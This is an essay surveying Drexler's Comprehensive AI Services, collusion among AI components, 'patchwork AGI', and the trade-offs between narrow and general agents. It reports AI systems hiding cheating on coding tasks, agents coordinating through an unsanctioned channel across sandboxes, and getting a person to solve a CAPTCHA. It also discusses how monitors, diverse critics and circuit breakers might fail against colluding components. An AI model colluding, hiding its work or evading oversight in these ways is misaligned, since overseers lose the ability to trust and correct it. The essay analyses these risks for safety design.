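A component that only translates or only writes Python does one job, but most useful work involves many. The best-known proposal for getting general ability from such components is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), which Drexler set out in his 2019 report. He takes general intelligence to mean the ability to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of skills. He argues that a large and growing collection of services could have that ability, even if each service delivers only bounded results with bounded time and resources. In principle, such a collection could do anything a general agent could.

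Drexler bases this on human organisations. A company that runs a chemical plant needs to know about organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. These subjects depend little on one another, so different people can learn them at the same time, and the company would gain little by merging their daily work. Coordinating the specialists is a separate job that overlaps only slightly with theirs. Drexler expects AI systems to benefit from the same division of labour. He adds that a single system running the plant would still have to perform all these tasks, but people would find it harder to see how it did so.

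Large language models have weakened part of this argument, because one network can now do decent work in all four subjects without anyone having to divide up the work. The safety of combining specialised components is a separate question from whether they can compete with such a network.

### Services that develop other services

A collection of services needs a way to send each task to a suitable service. Drexler imagines a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Broader services cover larger regions, and a gap between regions is a kind of task that no service can do yet.

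Neural networks could implement this by representing each task and each service as a vector (a list of numbers), with training that places tasks near the services that can perform them. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a task *t* and a service *s*, it is:

similarity = (*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| × |*s*|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose the two numbers in each vector describe how much a job involves images and text, respectively. A request for picture captions might be (3, 4). A captioning service at (4, 3) would score 0.96, a text-only service at (0, 5) would score 0.8, and an image-only service at (5, 0) would score 0.6, so the request would go to the captioning service. Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, which rarely have such simple meanings. Drexler notes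 that the retailer Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue on the scale of billions of items.

When no existing component can do a task, a service that develops services takes over. It might train a new component on demand, which is slow and expensive the first time, but the component can then be reused. If that fails, a broader research service could look for new network designs, training methods or data. Other services develop these development services in turn, in what Drexler describes as a loop rather than an infinite regress. A translation component therefore never has to improve itself. A different component improves it, and that component's task ends when it delivers the improved version.

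This arrangement also lets overseers monitor which services the system calls. It makes sense for a system that organises food production to call services for preparing and delivering food. If it started calling services for writing political messages, an overseer could notice this without understanding how any of the services works internally.

However, the limits on each component do not limit what people can order from the collection as a whole. Drexler acknowledges that a comprehensive set of services would include building a dangerous general agent for anyone who asked.

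### An engineering-design system

Drexler's most detailed example is a system that designs things for people to build. He chose a hard case, because a good design system needs to model the outside world, form plans and communicate with people. These same abilities would make it possible for a system to recruit people as unwitting tools, which Bostrom had warned a question-answering system might do.

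Drexler divides the work into the tasks below. He treats generating, simulating and scoring designs as one repeated process, but the table lists each step separately. The last column lists the limits that follow if developers give each component only its own task.

| Component | Input | Output | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational interface | Language, sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs | An informal description of what the client wants | Does not search for designs |
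| Specification | The informal description | Formal objectives, constraints and a general approach | Works only on the requirements, which the client can revise |
| Generator | The specification and earlier designs | Candidate designs | Cannot build anything, and has a fixed budget |
| Simulator | A candidate design | Its predicted performance | Does not choose between designs |
| Scorer | The predicted performance, the objectives and the constraints | A score | Cannot change the objectives |
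| Library | New designs | An indexed store of designs for reuse | Does not start any work |
| Screening | Finished designs from competing systems | Designs that are fit to build | Does not alter designs |
| Development services | New AI techniques and experience from finished products | Better versions of the other components | Work on other components, not on themselves |

Suppose a town wants a footbridge. The interface prompts the town to describe who will use the bridge, and the specification component turns "it shouldn't wobble" into a limit on vibration. The generator produces a thin arch design, the simulator predicts that it will sway, and the scorer lowers its score. The process repeats until the time or computing budget runs out, and the town then sees several options with their costs and risks. Drexler suggests that a component trained to predict human disapproval could catch constraints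 that nobody thought to mention, for example by flagging a cheap design that wheelchair users could not cross.

In this design, no single component needs all the abilities that worried Bostrom. The interface must understand people, but it leaves planning to the generator, which never talks to the client. Drexler expects real systems to use even narrower components, because designing a computer chip has little in common with designing an aircraft wing. He also notes that no component has the task of improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world, and he expects pressure for efficiency to suppress both, as in other bounded tasks.

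The least secure part is the loop from finished products back to the development services. If developers keep whichever versions sell the most designs, they select for effects on clients that no single component's training rewards. The interface, for example, might gradually become better at making mediocre bridges sound attractive. Krueger and colleagues found the same problem when an outer selection process undid the effect of myopic training. Drexler recognises the general danger and compares it to how competition produces news that spreads regardless of truth and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health.

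### Rational parts without a single goal

Drexler thinks it is a mistake to assume, as researchers often did in informal discussions in 2019, that a group of highly capable, rational AI systems would act as a single powerful agent. One of his reasons is that rationality in the technical sense requires so little.

The standard definition comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, it acts as though it were choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

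EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and *u*(*o*) is the number the agent's utility function assigns to that outcome. A system that never acts satisfies the conditions. So does one that acts only once, because it cannot be inconsistent. A translation component can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense without having a goal about the world.

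Even when every component has a utility function, the group may not have one. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents. A voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century shows the difficulty. Suppose three components judge bridge designs by cost, durability and appearance, and the system follows the majority:

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
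|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Durability | B | C | A |
| Appearance | C | A | B |

Although each component has consistent preferences, the system as a whole does not. Two of the three components prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the whole system would need *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible.

Drexler also points out that a client can consult one component and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent. Components can have opposing jobs, such as proposing a plan and criticising it, and it is useful to the client that they don't cooperate.

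These arguments show that a system of rational parts need not be a single agent, but it still could be one. If the designers of the bridge system replaced the vote with a rule that adds up the three scores, the whole system would have a utility function. Designers often want such a rule because it always produces a decision. Here it would be harmless because the function ranks only bridge designs, but a system whose combined function ranks states of the world would be more worrying.

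For example, someone could build Drexler's money-maximising system entirely from bounded services. One service would forecast the effects of possible trades, another would propose plans, a third would estimate how much money each plan would put into an account, and a fourth would carry out the best plan. Each task would end within minutes. If ordinary software ran the services in an endless loop and saved the results for the next round, the whole system would pursue money indefinitely, although none of its components would. It is an agent because it has an open-ended ranking of outcomes, keeps memory between rounds, and can act on the results. The footbridge system also saves earlier designs for reuse, but it ranks only bridge designs, it stops when the town has its options, and people decide whether to build anything.

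Drexler accepts that linked services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and says there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. He is less worried about broad tendencies in a large collection of services. An economy tends to acquire resources and improve its technology because its firms compete, and he thinks it would be misleading to say the economy has a will. But an economy can do great harm without a will, so the lack of a unified goal is less reassuring than it might appear.

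### Conditions for collusion

Components can also collude, or cooperate toward an end that their designers did not intend, which defeats the purpose of dividing up the system. In the footbridge system, the screening component might learn to approve unsafe designs from the generator. This danger matters most for proposals to have AI systems check one another. If powerful systems would inevitably collude, adding more of them would give no extra protection.

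Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion by choosing the right conditions:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few components | There are many components |
| It can succeed with only some of them | It fails unless all of them take part |
| The components have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories or opposing objectives |
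| They make repeated decisions and can all see one another's actions | They make single decisions and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that these circumstances hold | They lack much of this knowledge |

He thinks good design tends to produce the conditions in the right-hand column anyway. People who want the best answer to a question will ask several different systems, then have varied critics look for mistakes. Any one of the critics could expose a deception. Each component can be a fixed copy that remembers nothing from earlier questions, and developers have little reason to tell it more than its task requires.

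The value of varied critics is easy to calculate. If *n* critics each have a probability *p* of noticing a deceptive answer, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With ten independent critics and a *p* of 30%, the chance that at least one notices a deception is about 97%. If the critics are so similar that they all notice or all miss the same deceptions, the chance stays at 30% however many there are. This can happen without collusion if the critics share the same blind spots.

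More critics also raise more false alarms. If each of ten critics independently objects to 5% of honest answers, about 40% of honest answers will draw at least one objection. Someone must then decide which objections are correct, which may be difficult when people can't answer the question themselves.

Drexler considers an extreme objection, in which superintelligent systems work out from minimal evidence that others like them exist, and collude without ever communicating. He replies that systems this capable would also work out that some of the others were unlike them, including competitors and critics whose job was to expose them, and would therefore recognise that deception was risky. This reply is persuasive only if the other systems are different and the systems considering collusion believe it.

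These conditions come from reasoning about incentives, not from experiments on AI systems. Research on pricing supports one of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing the market, without communicating with each other. The algorithms make repeated decisions and can see the results of one another's actions, which is the situation Drexler advises designers to avoid. The finding also suggests that blocking communication between components may not be enough to stop them coordinating.

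### General ability that nobody designed

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree with Drexler that general ability could come from a combination of more limited systems, but they are more worried about it. They call the result a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Drexler mostly writes about systems that someone designs, while Tomašev and colleagues focus on general ability that appears in a network of AI agents from many companies without anyone planning it.

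Agents with different skills can work together to produce a financial report, for example. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. If enough agents can find one another and pass on work in this way, the network might eventually be able to do nearly everything people can.

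Tomašev and colleagues think economics favours this outcome, since a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and customers will often choose a cheaper specialist. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better system for assigning tasks. The network might not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from one another in a market. It could include people, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

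Such a network would be hard to recognise. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but there might be no clear point at which a network forms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information.

They also suggest that a group of agents could have goals of its own, and compare such groups to corporations, which some philosophers regard as agents with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. This idea directly challenges Drexler's view that bounded parts can keep a system safe. The example of the financial report does not support the idea, because the group has an ability that its members lack but A's request still determines what it is trying to do. A corporation's aims also depend on its legal structure and on people who already care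 about money and status. The paper presents a hypothesis about future networks and does not report a group of AI agents that acquired a goal none of its members had.

The two accounts differ most clearly over similarity between agents. Tomašev and colleagues list several advantages that groups of AI agents have over human organisations. The agents can exchange information very quickly, one coordinator can deal directly with all of them, and they may all be copies of the same model, which reduces conflict. Drexler argues that this similarity makes collusion easier. Both can be right, since a group that agrees about its task will also find it easier to agree about something its designers did not want.

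Some of the safeguards Tomašev and colleagues propose would give a network the structure that Drexler assumes a designer will provide. Each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and data it could use. Agents that run code could contact agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway, and agents would not be told how the monitoring works. An automatic circuit breaker would slow or stop activity if, for example, one group began to monopolise computing power. People would approve important actions, although the researchers warn that a capable system could overwhelm them with requests. The researchers still think a network might be easier to govern than a single general agent, because overseers can regulate exchanges between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

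### Present systems of sub-agents

The sub-agents in today's products are usually copies of one general model, or closely related models from the same company. They have different instructions, context and permitted tools, but largely the same knowledge. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's question, saves the plan, and launches several sub-agents to search for different parts of the answer at the same time. It then combines their findings and may launch more sub-agents. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

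In Anthropic's multi-agent system, the lead agent gives each sub-agent an objective, a format for its results, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of its task. Early versions gave much shorter instructions, such as to research "the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The system also launched as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions until Anthropic added rules about how much effort to spend on different questions. Small changes to the lead agent could still alter the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably, so testing each agent separately would not be enough.

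In Anthropic's tests, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. It did particularly well on questions that split into many independent searches, such as finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Some of the gain may come from using more tokens, since the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate test of finding obscure information online.

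In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by giving single agents and groups the same computing budget, tools and prompts. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Groups had their best result on financial analysis, where central coordination improved performance by 80.8%. On a game that required planning a sequence of steps, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Splitting the budget left each agent with less capacity for reasoning, and messages between agents left out information that a single agent would have kept. Groups also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

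The way the agents were organized affected how errors spread. Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and the system simply collected their results. With a central coordinator that checked results before combining them, the factor was 4.4. These figures are a rough guide for new tasks, because the statistical model in the study explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. However, the model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out task configurations.

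A central check that catches ordinary mistakes may still miss collusion or a blind spot the coordinator shares with its sub-agents. It also makes the system depend heavily on one component. If the coordinator pursues the wrong goal, it can divide the work so that every sub-agent's task looks harmless.

### Which of Drexler's conditions sub-agents break

Current systems meet some of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion. They can include many sub-agents, and each one usually starts without memories of earlier tasks. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, sub-agents could not coordinate with one another while they worked. However, the company expected to move toward agents that run at the same time and create new sub-agents as needed, which would give them more opportunities to coordinate.

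Other conditions hold only in part. A sub-agent makes a long series of decisions rather than a single one, and the lead agent sees the results before deciding what to do next. Collusion also need not involve every component, since a lead agent and one sub-agent could be enough to put a false claim into a report unless another component checks the claim and can object.

These systems most clearly break the diversity condition. Two copies of a model have the same weights and training history. Telling one to propose an answer and the other to criticise it gives them different roles, but if training left the model with an unintended goal, both copies will have it. Each can also predict the other's behaviour fairly well by working out what it would do in the same position. Using a larger and a smaller model from the same company probably helps a little, but the two may have learned from much of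 the same data and feedback.

Using copies of a general model as components also weakens the protection that comes from limiting what each component knows. In a system of specialists, the component that checks a bridge for vibration might know nothing about the client. A copy of a general model already knows a lot about people, computers and how developers test AI systems. Giving it a separate context window hides the details of the current job but doesn't remove this background knowledge.

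Separate workspaces can also fail to prevent agents from coordinating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned channel and worked together over several days. Having many agents offers little protection when some can collude successfully without the rest.

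Designers can restore some diversity without building every component from scratch. They can choose critics from a different developer, fine-tune them on different data, or train them to find faults in other models' work. They can also give components different knowledge, as Roland and colleagues did by running one network with different removable modules. But those components would still share most of their weights, so removing modules would limit each component's knowledge without making the components independent.

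Diversity may also improve a system's work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which reviews earlier research on groups of agents that develop software, notes that adding agents eventually stops improving performance and can reduce it. Researchers have blamed this partly on agents that are too alike and produce redundant results, and partly on the effort of coordination. Using critics from different developers would address the redundancy but might make coordination harder, because agents with less in common have to explain more to one another.

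## Whether narrow components can match general agents

Developers will use narrow components only if they accept the disadvantages. A company that splits its work among bounded services may lose customers to a rival whose general agent does the work better or more cheaply. Arguments about whether narrow components can match general agents often mix up the best result each design can achieve, the cost of each task, and the work of dividing a job into parts. A narrow system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

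### The advantages of choosing actions

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that systems limited to giving answers will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. People want to reach their destination, not just to receive good directions, and a person who must approve every decision slows the whole process down. Let *h* be the share of the original time that the person takes. Even if the AI's share falls to zero:

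greatest possible speed-up = 1 / *h*

If a human overseer takes half the time of each decision by a trading program, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of its decisions. Gwern also cites advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, he says, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse. He allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

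His second reason is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except answering. If *T* is the set of policies open to a tool, *A* is the larger set open to an agent, and *V* is the value of a policy's results, then:

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

This compares the best possible policies, which training may not find. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. *V* also leaves out any harm that the designers forgot to count.

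Gwern also gives more practical reasons. Suppose a system must find, to within 0.001, the point between 0 and 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly placed examples, it needs roughly 1,000. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about 10. Networks also perform better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions not found in the human games. Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train.

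Most of these choices take place inside the computer. AlphaGo chose its own practice games, but its goal concerned only the game, so a system can have many of the advantages Gwern describes without any access to the outside world. His argument is stronger when the useful data must come from the outside world. In his example of a robot arm, random movements would produce almost no successful grips, so the robot has to try a movement, see what happens and try a better one.

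### Whether effectiveness produces drive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whether or not their engineers want them to. They cite an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated users), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. Longer tasks require more initiative, and AI companies are training models for them because customers and investors want agents.

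Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased specification gaming, which gives this claim some support. But the examples all involve general language models, so they don't show that a narrow component becomes driven as it improves. AlphaZero became very strong at chess without taking any initiative outside the game. The claim is most plausible for long, varied tasks, where training rewards a model for getting past obstacles that nobody anticipated.

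### Drexler's answer and the case for specialisation

Drexler accepts that people want powerful AI but denies that they need general agents to get it. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. When needs change, services that develop other services can add what is missing. He concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value". Engineers can also test a separate component, such as one for vision, by itself and reuse it in another product. Drexler still expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to build one.

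Gwern and Drexler both rely partly on definitions. Gwern's agents can do anything a tool can, because an agent can choose not to act. Drexler's comprehensive services include useful agents and the service of coordinating everything else. So each can claim that his preferred design can do whatever the other's can. A developer can't tell from these definitions which design will do a particular job at a lower cost.

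*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialisation mainly on grounds of security and engineering. Training a general model requires very varied data, which makes private or malicious material harder to find and remove. A model that accepts long inputs also gives an attacker more room for text that gets around its safeguards. Engineers can give a specialised module only the access its job requires, so a fault or an attack does less damage. The paper's example of a successful module is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of any file. Researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades because it does only one thing.

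El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. By this definition, a huge language model that offers only translation is specialised, even if it contains much knowledge about other subjects. Their argument for limited access still applies to such a model, but their argument about training data does not.

They also discuss a statistical argument against specialisation, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures *k* unrelated quantities, where *k* is at least 3, and each measurement *xᵢ* has normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. The James–Stein estimator instead shrinks them all toward zero:

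estimate of quantity *i* = [1 − (*k* − 2) / (*x*₁² + … + *xₖ*²)] × *xᵢ*

Measurements of 2, 1 and 2 become about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. Whatever the true values are, the adjusted values have a smaller total squared error on average than the original measurements. Learning from all the data together can therefore beat learning about each subject separately, even if the subjects are unrelated.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this result leaves out how much computation is needed and assumes all the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so a developer who cares about one quantity might get a worse estimate of it.

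### Tasks that resist division

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that Drexler's proposal faces a dilemma, because it is hard to ensure that powerful services are safe and hard to combine weak ones into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide is writing his comments on Drexler's ideas. He had to keep an overall impression of the ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes essays. He doesn't object to modules, only to requiring that people specify or even understand each module's job, because networks that learn their own internal structure have tended to outperform those with structures people designed.

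Ngo also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to merge them into one system, especially if that system can learn new tasks quickly. An overseer must also decide which services to combine for an unfamiliar job. It would need broad knowledge of the world, and training it to carry out and monitor complex plans might require very long episodes. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well such a divided overseer could compete.

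The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is more sympathetic in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He compares AI services to machines that replaced different abilities of the human body. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers did better at each by building the car, the crane and the gun separately. He doubts that this approach works for every task. People planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, have few past cases to learn from, so they rely on common sense gained from thousands of other subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such work needs broad knowledge and perhaps new kinds of AI, but says it can still be provided as a service.

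Alexander also asks whether agents might be easier to train than services, for example by letting systems learn in simulated worlds, and whether high intelligence eventually requires a system to choose what to investigate. He reaches no firm conclusion about which design will win, but he expects pressure to build agents if services prove less effective.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The success of foundation models supports Ngo's point about shared faculties, but it doesn't settle whether such a model must also have open-ended goals.

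### Mathematics and science

Specialised systems beat the best human players at chess and Go, but in contest mathematics general models have since scored higher than specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes machine-checkable proofs, and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

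The two contests had different problems, and neither system was purely specialised or purely general. AlphaProof trained on problems that a general language model had translated into formal language, while Google DeepMind had given its 2025 model extra training in mathematical reasoning. The specialised system still had the advantage that a simple program can check its formal proofs, whereas ordinary written proofs need a more capable judge.

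Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting suit specialised systems better. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on laboratory measurements of protein structures and GraphCast on decades of weather records, and ordinary text contains little of this information. A general agent also doesn't need to match AlphaFold's skill, because it can decide when a structure prediction is needed, run AlphaFold and read the result.

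### Small models for routine work

Many tasks that companies give to agents are much more repetitive than mathematics. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most of this work doesn't need a large model. They count a model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 generally meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper comes from researchers at NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and made some of the small models they praise.

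Belcak and colleagues propose recording the requests that an agent sends to its large model, grouping similar requests, and fine-tuning a small model on each group. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples would be enough. They estimate that specialised small models could handle about 60% of the requests in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company, 40% in a workflow tool called Open Operator, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on their judgement of the kinds of work involved and did not test them by replacing the models. They concede that a large central model may be easier to keep in constant use than many specialised ones, which could cancel some of the savings from using small models.

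A small model can sometimes also outperform a much larger one. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites an 8-billion-parameter model that researchers trained to choose tools from a library of more than ten thousand. It outperformed a 402-billion-parameter model on ToolBench, a test of using real software services. However, choosing a tool is a single narrow step, and an agent must also decide what to do with the result.

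*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on seven complete business tasks. The study adapted the harness (the instructions, tools and control software around a model) without retraining the models. Another AI agent studied the small model's failures and repeatedly edited the harness to prevent them. In one task, processing equipment requests within departmental budgets, a large model scored 97.3%. A small model scored 75.0% with the original harness and 98.3% with the adapted one, at 8% of the large model's cost.

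Across three families of small models, the adapted harnesses significantly improved performance in 16 of the 21 task-model combinations, but closed the gap with the large model in only seven. The best small model recovered 89.7% of the large model's performance at 4% of the cost. The method worked better when tasks followed a stable routine, and stronger small models gained more from it than weaker ones.

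In the budget task, the new harness gave the model a fixed plan, removed tools it didn't need, and stopped it from sending the same message twice. These changes narrowed the model's options and made it more accurate. Even a company with no interest in safety could therefore have a commercial reason to limit what a component can do in routine work.

### A general leader with cheaper helpers

For longer tasks, a company can keep a general agent in charge and use cheaper models for part of the work. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested this with GPT-6.1-Sol, a large general model from OpenAI, which led each task and handed routine work, such as finding code and running tests, to sub-agents. The sub-agents ran on GPT-6.1-Sol in some versions and on small models with 27 billion or 2 billion parameters in others. The lead agent had a short instruction to delegate work that involved many tool calls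 but do the main programming itself.

The table shows results on 50 programming tasks from DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs. The cost column includes only what the researchers paid for GPT-6.1-Sol.

| Sub-agents | Instruction about delegating | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| 27-billion-parameter model | No | 28 | 55% |
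| 27-billion-parameter model | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| 2-billion-parameter model | No | 22 | 51% |
| 2-billion-parameter model | Yes | 30 | 34% |

Using the large model throughout scored highest, although a difference of a few tasks out of 50 may be due to chance. Using small sub-agents was much cheaper and solved about as many tasks as the original arrangement. Even at commercial rates for the 27-billion-parameter model, the total cost would have been only 38%. The median task took longer with this model, 38 minutes instead of 25.

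The small models could not have done these jobs alone. On 30 of the tasks, the larger of the two solved five and the smaller solved none. Both are also general language models with less capacity, so the experiment shows that small models can do narrow work under a capable leader, but it doesn't test components with narrow knowledge.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues' economic argument helps explain the savings. They cite David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that a less capable producer can still be useful to one that is better at everything. GPT-6.1-Sol is probably better than the small models at searching through code, but each token it produces costs eight times as much as one from the 27-billion-parameter model, so it makes sense to save the large model for the steps where its ability makes the most difference.

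### The work of dividing a job

Dividing a job well takes extra work. About three fifths of the savings in Gu and Lin's experiment came from the instruction about delegation, and the rest from using a cheaper model. Without that instruction, using the smallest model also reduced the number of tasks solved. On coding tasks that the large model could finish in fewer than 25 calls, delegation cut its cost to about 60% of the original, but raised it in 11% of cases. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter of the original.

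A group of small agents still needs a capable leader. *Rethinking Scale* (Xinlin Wang, 2026) compared models with fewer than 10 billion parameters working alone, with tools, and in groups. A single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while groups added cost for limited gains.

If a job repeats often enough, a company can recover the cost of dividing it up. Let *D* be the one-off cost of designing a narrow system, *g* the cost of each task with a general agent, and *n* the cost with the narrow system. The number of tasks needed to recover the design cost is:

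*N* = *D* / (*g* − *n*)

In Yang and colleagues' budget example, the large model cost $0.22 per request and the adapted small model cost 8% of that, a saving of about $0.20. If designing the harness cost $1,000, the company would recover the money after about 5,000 requests. It would not recover the money on a job that arises only once, so a general agent that can start work immediately is cheaper overall for such a job, even if each of its steps costs more.

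### Which tasks favour each design

Narrow components do best on tasks, such as processing budget requests, that repeat, have a stable form, and produce results someone can check. Specialised training also helps when the important data are missing from ordinary text, as with protein structures, or when mistakes would be so serious that engineers need to test a component thoroughly by itself.

General agents have the advantage when each job is different and its parts depend heavily on one another. An engineer repairing unfamiliar software may have to change the whole plan after one failed test, and a component that sees only its own step may lack the information to recognise that. General knowledge is also more useful for tasks with few past examples, such as Alexander's nuclear defence. Some narrow skills may also need broad training, as Michaud and colleagues found with their parity tasks.

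Many jobs mix narrow tasks with general ones. A company can use narrow components for invoices, forecasts and translations while a general agent decides its strategy. Ngo is most concerned about the general agent's role. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has a reason to remove the executive to become more efficient. The combined system might then receive an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than others.
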